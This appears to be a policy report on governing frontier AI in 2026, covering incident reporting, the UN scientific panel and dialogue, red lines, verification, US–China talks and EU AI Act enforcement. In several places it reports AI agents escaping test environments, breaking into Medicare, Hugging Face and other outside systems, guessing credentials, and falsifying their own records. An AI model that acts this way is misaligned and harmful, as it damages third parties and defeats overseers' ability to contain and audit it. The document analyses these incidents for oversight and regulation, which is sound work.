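Hugging Face learned within days who had attacked it. The Australian government, by contrast, did not hear until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

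A health agency that doesn't know about a breach cannot look for stolen data, warn patients or fix the security flaw. None of the rules in the table of deadlines gives a foreign government a right to be told about a breach, and the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would not help Australia.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The list gives other developers examples to learn from, and few companies have been as open. But OpenAI chose which cases to include and when to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list covers nearly all such cases or a small fraction.

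### What aviation does differently

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including the treatment of near misses, the anonymity of reporters, and the roles of mandatory and voluntary channels. In aviation, operators must report accidents and certain serious events, while pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can voluntarily report mistakes that harmed nobody.

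In the United States, voluntary aviation safety reports go to NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which has the power to punish people. NASA has no such power, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

SB 53 has some of these features. It protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic dangers, and members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Developers file their reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the California Legislature has exempted the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state must publish anonymised summaries each year. But the law does not spare people a penalty for promptly admitting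 an honest mistake, as aviation does. An engineer who had approved restarting the tests on 7 July would have had little incentive to say so.

Offering leniency to whole companies that report incidents would be riskier than offering it to individuals, since a developer could report a reckless decision to escape the consequences. Aviation addresses this problem by separating investigation from blame. Under international rules, accident investigators aim only to prevent further accidents. US law keeps the official accident report out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. A similar rule for AI would let investigators question staff frankly while still allowing a harmed company, such as Hugging Face, to sue for damages.

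Anonymity would be harder to achieve, because there are so few frontier developers that a report's details might identify the company. Evidence from AI incidents can also be less reliable than a flight recorder, which a pilot cannot easily rewrite. Some of the agents in the OpenAI tests falsified parts of their own records, so developers need to keep logs where the agents under test cannot change them.

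## Measures that need agreement between states

A government can require developers in its own country to report incidents, but not developers abroad. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. Cross-border warnings are one of several measures that depend on states acting together. So far, governments have created a scientific panel and an annual discussion at the United Nations, but they have not agreed on any worldwide limit on what a frontier developer may build or release.

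### Tasks that one state cannot do alone

Banks in many countries may depend on the same AI model, so a weakness that one country discovers matters to all of them. In 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told G20 finance ministers that AI was a new threat to the global financial system. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, by Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), adds that one exploited weakness can spread rapidly when many institutions use the same few models and cloud providers. A national regulator can collect reports from its own banks, but it needs arrangements with regulators in other countries to pass those reports on in time.

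A state that limits the most dangerous uses of AI on its own may not prevent them. If it forbids its developers to release models that could help someone build a biological weapon, a criminal can look for a model elsewhere. The state may also fear that it is giving its rivals an advantage without reducing the risk. An agreement eases that fear only if each side can verify that the others are complying.

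Governments also need shared evidence, because they are unlikely to agree on a limit if they disagree about what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues offers one assessment, but most governments have not nominated an adviser to it.

Most countries have no frontier developers. According to the United Nations panel's July 2026 report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. A limit that neither country accepted would therefore not cover most frontier models. Other countries would have to trust someone else's test results unless they had help to run their own tests.

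### From an advisory report to a UN panel

The present UN arrangements go back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the 39-member High-level Advisory Body, which appeared in September 2024. It made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a regular policy dialogue on AI governance;
- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network for building capacity;
- a global fund for AI;
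- a global framework for AI data;
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The advisory body thought states might need an inspection agency with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious, but it did not recommend one.

Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They took almost another year to settle the terms, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

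Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the UN General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Besides its annual report, the panel can issue thematic briefs, such as the one on agents in September 2026.

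The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the members. The result was 117 to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list of members, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank.

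Two Americans and two Chinese nationals sit on the panel, so the US government's objection has not kept American scientists out of it.

### Whether the panel is independent

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises several doubts about the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although governments broadly agreed that the panel should be free of such companies' influence. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence.

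The compromise was a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should set its rules. Oweke contrasts this with the UN's scientific bodies on climate change (the IPCC) and biodiversity (IPBES). In both, a meeting of all member states sets the rules, and governments review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. This gives governments a stake in the findings, but the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each assessment and IPBES about three. The AI panel finished its preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

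The panel has disclosure rules, and its few company employees could not carry a "broad consensus" of 40 people alone. Companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how developers work. These are fair answers to concerns about membership, but they don't address the gap in procedure. In February, the United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Such rules would let outsiders check, for example, whether an employee of a developer had drafted a passage about that developer's models.

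An assessment of AI that took six years to produce would be too out of date to be useful, but governments cannot review every line of an annual report without delaying it. The panel therefore has to earn trust through open methods and outside reviewers.

### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had hoped that the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. San Francisco is where states signed the UN Charter, a binding treaty, in 1945. The Geneva meeting led to a non-binding 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on 8 September.

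The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging agreement, though few delegations would have rejected any of them before the meeting. First, AI holds promise for development but also carries risks. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit. Third, governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout a system's life. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet.

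The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The participants did not agree on most of what a treaty would have to settle, including which risks need common rules, who would write the rules, and whether a new body should enforce them.

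In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three lawyers compared written statements on AI governance from states and groups of states. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. Statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The omission is only weak evidence of opposition, since Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention. The lawyers also found very little in the statements about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. They thought real commitments were most likely on access to AI and the ability to govern it.

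#### Whether talking replaces rules

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) mainly objects that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. Researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, so another forum may only postpone action. Aneja and Gupta also note that the United States stayed away or took only a marginal part, and that the meeting largely ignored AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The resolution limits the dialogue to non-military matters, which explains the neglect of warfare but not of surveillance.

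According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a side event in Geneva also complained that it is rarely clear how contributions from outside government affect the outcome of international meetings. More than half of the written suggestions to the dialogue came from Asia and Africa, so a published list of the suggestions and what became of them would be useful.

One reply is that meetings can give direction while regulation follows, as the moderator of another event argued, according to the Global Network Initiative. The OECD principles did this by giving later lawmakers a common vocabulary. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, points out that the UN can bring all countries together on formally equal terms. Including every country also makes it hard to agree on more than minimal commitments.

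The first dialogue, in Geneva, changed no developer's obligations, as critics rightly say, but the resolution gave it no power to do so. The second has a more demanding task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". It takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the results feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. A text that assigned a specific measure to a specific body by a certain date would be a clear advance on the first dialogue.

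Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the dialogue's work on safe AI, propose steps that could be taken sooner. They want a formal process for bringing the panel's evidence into the discussions, and a common safety baseline drawn from texts such as the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. They also want independent testers to check new systems against agreed capability thresholds before release. A baseline could save smaller countries a lot of work, but copying voluntary promises into a UN document would not make them enforceable.

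### The call for red lines

Red lines are limits that no developer or government may cross, whatever the benefit. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations called on governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Their examples of what to prohibit included letting AI control nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval. With less than a month left, the UN process has produced no draft, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

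Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who now chair the UN panel, backed the call for red lines. Their support gives sceptical governments a reason to check the panel's work for advocacy, although its preliminary report does not recommend red lines.

The argument for a ban is strongest where a single failure could kill many people and no one could undo it. A ban also protects cautious developers from being undercut by reckless ones. The main argument against bans is that a vague one either forbids ordinary research or has no effect. A ban on "self-replication", for instance, could cover a routine program that starts extra copies of an AI agent to share out its work.

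Limits on how AI is used are easier to define than limits on what it can do, but harder to verify. A state can promise that a human will make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but no state will let a rival's inspectors study its command software to check. A limit on a model's ability to design a pathogen is easier to test in a laboratory, provided states first agree on the details of the test, since small differences in method affected the scores in the institutes' joint exercises.

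The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025. It connects red lines to incident reports from real use, which can show where a limit is needed and whether someone has crossed it. The experts' suggestions, which were not a consensus, included shared databases to help countries spot patterns early. These would help only if investigators could also examine the systems involved. METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI invited it. A treaty would need to give investigators a right of entry.

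### Verification as the test

Whether a state keeps a promise depends partly on its chance of being caught. Let G be what it gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if others find out, and d the probability that they do. Cheating does not pay if:

dL > (1 − d)G, which means d > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain twice as much from an undetected violation as it would lose by being caught, inspectors must detect more than two-thirds of violations to deter it. Suppose they would find a secret data centre 90% of the time, but secret retraining of an existing model only 20% of the time. Only the ban on secret data centres would hold. Governments do not calculate this precisely, and some keep promises for other reasons, but the formula shows why an agreement needs either good detection or heavy penalties.

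Proposals for an international AI agency usually borrow from existing bodies:

| Model | What carries over to AI | What does not, or is missing | Power to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Joint assessment of evidence | Assessments lasting six to seven years | None |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Declarations and inspections, applied to chips and data centres | Control of a material that nobody can copy | Fair for very large training runs, poor for finished models |
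| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Common standards, audits of national regulators, joint accident inquiries | A competent regulator in nearly every country | Indirect, through national regulators |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese proposal) | Help with capacity, alignment of rules and standards | Inspectors | None in the 2025 outline |

#### A nuclear model

Under IAEA agreements, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and compare their measurements with the records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy would be worrying.

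Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent. They are expensive, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The United Nations panel reports that single companies hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps of production, including ASML in chip-making machines and TSMC in leading-edge chip production. States could register chips when a factory sells them and let inspectors visit the data centres that buy them.

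Suppose states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. A developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The run takes:

10^26 / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

Inspectors would have months to notice the run. But if better methods cut the computation needed for the same ability to a tenth, the developer could finish in 29 days, and the run would fall below the threshold for declaration. This is already a problem, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold.

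Finished models are even harder to control than chips, because a thief can copy the weights onto ordinary storage devices and counting chips would not reveal the copies. Inspectors would also need access to a data centre's software or records to be sure whether it was serving customers or training a model further.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections voluntarily. An AI agency would instead have to begin with the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse inspections. Chip inspections could help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but not a general ban on dangerous models.

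#### An aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits the national authorities that certify aircraft and airlines. This arrangement suits AI better in one respect, because a national regulator could examine a model and share only its conclusions, so governments would not have to show their companies' secrets to a world agency.

States could also apply aviation's rules for accident investigations to AI. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed and built may take part. Under a similar rule, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach, with American investigators taking part.

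Few countries have an authority that could certify a frontier model, so an aviation-style body would have to help countries create regulators before it could usefully audit them. Enforcement would also be harder than in aviation, because a country can refuse landing rights to an unsafe foreign airline but would struggle to keep out a model whose weights are free to download.

### The American and Chinese positions

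The United States told the General Assembly that the panel and the dialogue were "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In its view, the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

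There are serious arguments against measures that need agreement between states. American companies would bear much of the cost of a worldwide limit on AI, and a secretive state might agree to one and ignore it. The UN is also slow. Seventeen months passed between the adoption of the Global Digital Compact and the appointment of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have increased five- to 19-fold in those 17 months.

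These arguments count more against a cumbersome UN regulator than against agreements in general. Verification is the remedy for the worry that others will cheat. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay also note that the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for slower development in September 2026, so the industry is not united against a limit.

China supports a larger role for the UN. Its proposals include a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system centred on the UN. It was written for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several foreign universities.

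Zeng and colleagues support their case with the OECD monitor's count of AI risk incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Because the monitor counts news coverage, the rise is poor evidence of how fast harm is growing. Zeng and colleagues also criticise export controls and "technological blockades", which China has an interest in ending. China's programme offers developing countries help they want, and a new organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over how they receive it. Foreign governments will find it easier to trust China's support for common safety rules if it also accepts outside checks on its own developers.

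### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The outlook for talks between the United States and China was poor in the middle of the year, when Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) as a briefing for a July meeting. But after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

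Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

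The missing text matters because "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on, so each side could later claim to have kept its word. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House recorded in writing that Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other governments could quote that promise, although it was narrower and equally hard to verify.

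The incident channel may prove more useful than the broad statements. Neither side would have to limit its developers or admit inspectors, and a quick warning about an escaped AI agent could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel needs a list of events to report, a deadline for reporting them and staff on duty at both ends. Regular test messages would let each side check that the other was answering.

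### Capacity and a voice for other countries

Developing countries want a say in how AI is governed, as well as protection from other people's mistakes. In February, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for frameworks that guarantee developing countries' "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance, according to the UN. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The first figure predates the Geneva dialogue, where many of these countries had a seat.

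A country that cannot test a model may discover its faults only when its citizens encounter them. A developer in California is unlikely to notice a translation error in Tigrinya, which has between 7 and 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. According to the United Nations panel, machine translation into the language has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides".

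The panel lists several remedies, including national or regional AI safety institutes, secondments for regulators' technical staff, and computing credits for local developers. Regional institutes seem the most practical for small countries, which could share expensive computers and specialists, with each country supplying people who know its languages. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a trust fund, like the one that supports the climate panel, to pay for participation in meetings. They also want pilot schemes in which a few countries' regulators would test products together.

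Funding is a clear weakness of the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources" and left travel support to voluntary donors, whose contributions must be made public. Disclosure reduces the risk of hidden influence, but a poor country cannot plan a testing institute around donations that may stop.

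People also disagree about what the money should buy. Aneja and Gupta object to the UN's assumption that more access to AI is always good, and ask which companies profit from spreading an unreliable technology. Their objection is strongest against subsidised subscriptions, which can make a country more dependent on a foreign supplier without giving it any way to check the product. It is much weaker against training evaluators. Donors could therefore report how many models a country's own staff have tested in local languages, and what developers have corrected as a result, instead of how many people have received access.

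## How the measures become law

No worldwide agreement limits frontier developers, so the binding rules they face come from the EU and from national and state governments. Lawmakers have borrowed definitions and procedures from international bodies and added regulators who can demand answers and impose fines.

### Routes from voluntary text to legal duty

The simplest way to turn a measure into law is to copy a definition. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD definition. Both texts describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and both list the same four examples of outputs. They also specify that the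 system's objectives may be explicit or implicit and that its outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The OECD adds in a separate sentence that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The EU put both points in the definition itself, which says that an AI system has "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a model that stops learning before release still counts as an AI system.

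The OECD uses this definition to set the scope of voluntary principles, but in the Act the same definition helps decide whether the bank in the loan example has legal duties. A model that infers from past loans who will repay is an AI system, and credit scoring is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the bank will have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. A program that rejects everyone below an income set by the bank's staff probably infers nothing and would fall outside the Act, even if the rule were just as unfair. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview links to guidelines that help companies decide whether a system meets the definition.

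When several countries share a definition of an AI system, a company can keep one list of its AI systems for all of them. Its duties can still differ from country to country, because the OECD principles contain no tests, deadlines or penalties, and lawmakers in each country have to write their own.

A code of practice can gain legal effect without becoming law. The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model developers in fairly broad terms, and the EU's code supplies the detail. Developers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that don't sign still have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

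Technical standards offer developers more protection than a code. Under Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to support EU law. A developer that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself create the presumption.

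This route depends on the standards being ready. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies that would assess compliance were behind schedule. These delays placed a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected.

Public bodies can impose measures through purchasing without new legislation. The city in the welfare example could refuse any bid that came without a HUDERIA assessment, and its contract could include a right to test the model on old cases. A supplier that broke those terms could lose the contract, though the terms would bind only the supplier that signed it. The city could do this now, a year before the EU's high-risk duties begin.

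### The EU rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Each company must keep certain documentation for authorities and for businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

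The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Future of Life Institute, *Article 51*). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below a threshold ten times higher, so the EU's rule probably covers more frontier models than a 10^26 threshold would.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission says these risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers must also protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

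The code's safety and security chapter turns these duties into a procedure. A developer writes a safety framework, identifies the systemic risks of each model, and uses criteria it set beforehand to decide whether those risks are acceptable. It puts safeguards in place, assigns responsibility for the risks within the company, and in most cases brings in outside evaluators. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. After a serious incident, it must reassess the risks and, if they are no longer acceptable, add safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Much of the procedure resembles the Seoul commitments, but developers that sign the code are accountable to a regulator.

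The European Commission publishes the list of signatories, which includes Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list does not show whether the signatories are keeping their commitments.

| Measure | Voluntary international text | EU counterpart for general-purpose models | Legal duty? |
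|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Hiroshima code | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Testing | Seoul commitments | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Audit | ISO/IEC 42001 | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions | No, only through the code |
| Publication | Hiroshima reporting framework | Summary of training content | Yes, for nearly all models |
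| Incident reporting | OECD common form | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Penalty | None | Fines and limits on sale | Yes |

The Act is weakest on audit. It does not require an independent audit of a frontier developer as a whole, so the regulator has to check for itself whether the company's documents are accurate.

### Powers, fines and staff

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

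The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

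How well a fine deters depends on how likely it is. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion expects to gain €60 million by launching a model before finishing its tests. The largest possible fine is €300 million, so the early launch loses money on average only if the chance of receiving that fine is above 20%. A smaller fine would have to be more likely. Having to withdraw the model from the EU could cost a company with many European customers much more, so for such a company it is the stronger threat.

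The AI Office has few people to detect violations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Earlier that year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in the news service Agence Europe. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on how well people can monitor models and on incidents in which developers lost control of them, the European Commission reports.

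The office also relies on outsiders for information. It has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, and another for businesses that build on someone else's model. These channels may be more useful than another form for developers to fill in, since an employee may know about a test result that the company left out of its reports.

### What the EU has postponed

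The July 2026 amendments put off the rules for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models. The National Law Review and the European Commission give the new dates.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
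| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The EU can now act against a developer whose model might help someone attack a power station. Because of the postponement, it cannot yet enforce the high-risk duties on a bank whose model wrongly rejects older applicants, though other laws, including those against discrimination, still protect those applicants.

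Lawmakers also weakened one duty permanently. The original Act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, and need not guarantee any particular level of it. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

Some other amendments loosened the law, but the new ban tightened it. The ban covers systems whose providers intend them to make such images, and systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make them if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them. For this one harm, the filters and refusal training that voluntary texts only recommend have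 therefore become a condition of selling the product.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission already faces a difficult case under its new powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

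By late August the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. The requests covered how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models in use. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

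*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. The Commission replied that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

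The Commission seems to read the Act's duty to report incidents as covering at least some incidents that occur during tests. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May. OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software written in Ruby.

### Whether the research exemption applies

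Lawyers disagree about this because the AI Act is built like a product safety law. Most of its duties begin when a company places something on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. Several provisions in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act could put earlier work out of reach:

- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.
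- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or a system is put into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

The exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers often have to test a model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, and a university may build a model that nobody outside its laboratory will use. If every experiment had to meet the same requirements as a finished product, developers might test less and discover some dangerous abilities only after release.

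The Commission told Soares that, despite the exemption, duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main pretraining run. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU is also responsible for how it handled the model's risks before the sale. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, considers the matter unsettled, particularly for unreleased models.

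In the Hugging Face breach, the exemption is more likely to cover OpenAI's internal research model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may already have been on sale in the EU. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that never leave the company. The definition gives this view some support because it excludes models used for research "before they are placed on the market", which fits a model on its way to release better than one that will never be sold. Using an AI system inside a company can also count as putting it into service, but only if the use takes place in the EU.

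The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. The break-in reached Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in an isolated environment, so it could argue that the break-in was an accident and not a real-world test. The Commission could reply that an environment with a way out to the internet was never properly isolated. OpenAI's argument fits the text more closely, although accepting it would put planned, supervised trials under stricter rules than uncontrolled escapes.

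OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing, since the breach took place in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August.

If the exemption holds for the research model, the Act covers harm a model might do to future customers but not harm it has already done to a stranger. The lifecycle reading only partly closes this gap, because a company could avoid it by abandoning the model after an incident. Similarly, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says a developer ordered to withdraw a model can reply that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify what developers must do to prevent the next incident, such as keeping models off the internet until they have solved the safety problems.

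EU lawmakers could also make the main duties apply from a set point in development, such as when training passes 10^25 operations. That would cover the most powerful research models but almost no university experiments. Until then, Hugging Face would have to rely on other EU laws, which exempt research must still follow under Article 2(8). But Gori notes that under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. A court would then have to examine what the developer did to contain the model.

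### Laws outside the EU

Some American states have moved their rules closer to the development of models. California's SB 53 counts the computation used to retrain a model towards the law's threshold, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by training a model in several stages and counting only the first. An Illinois law on AI safety measures expressly regulates the development of models.

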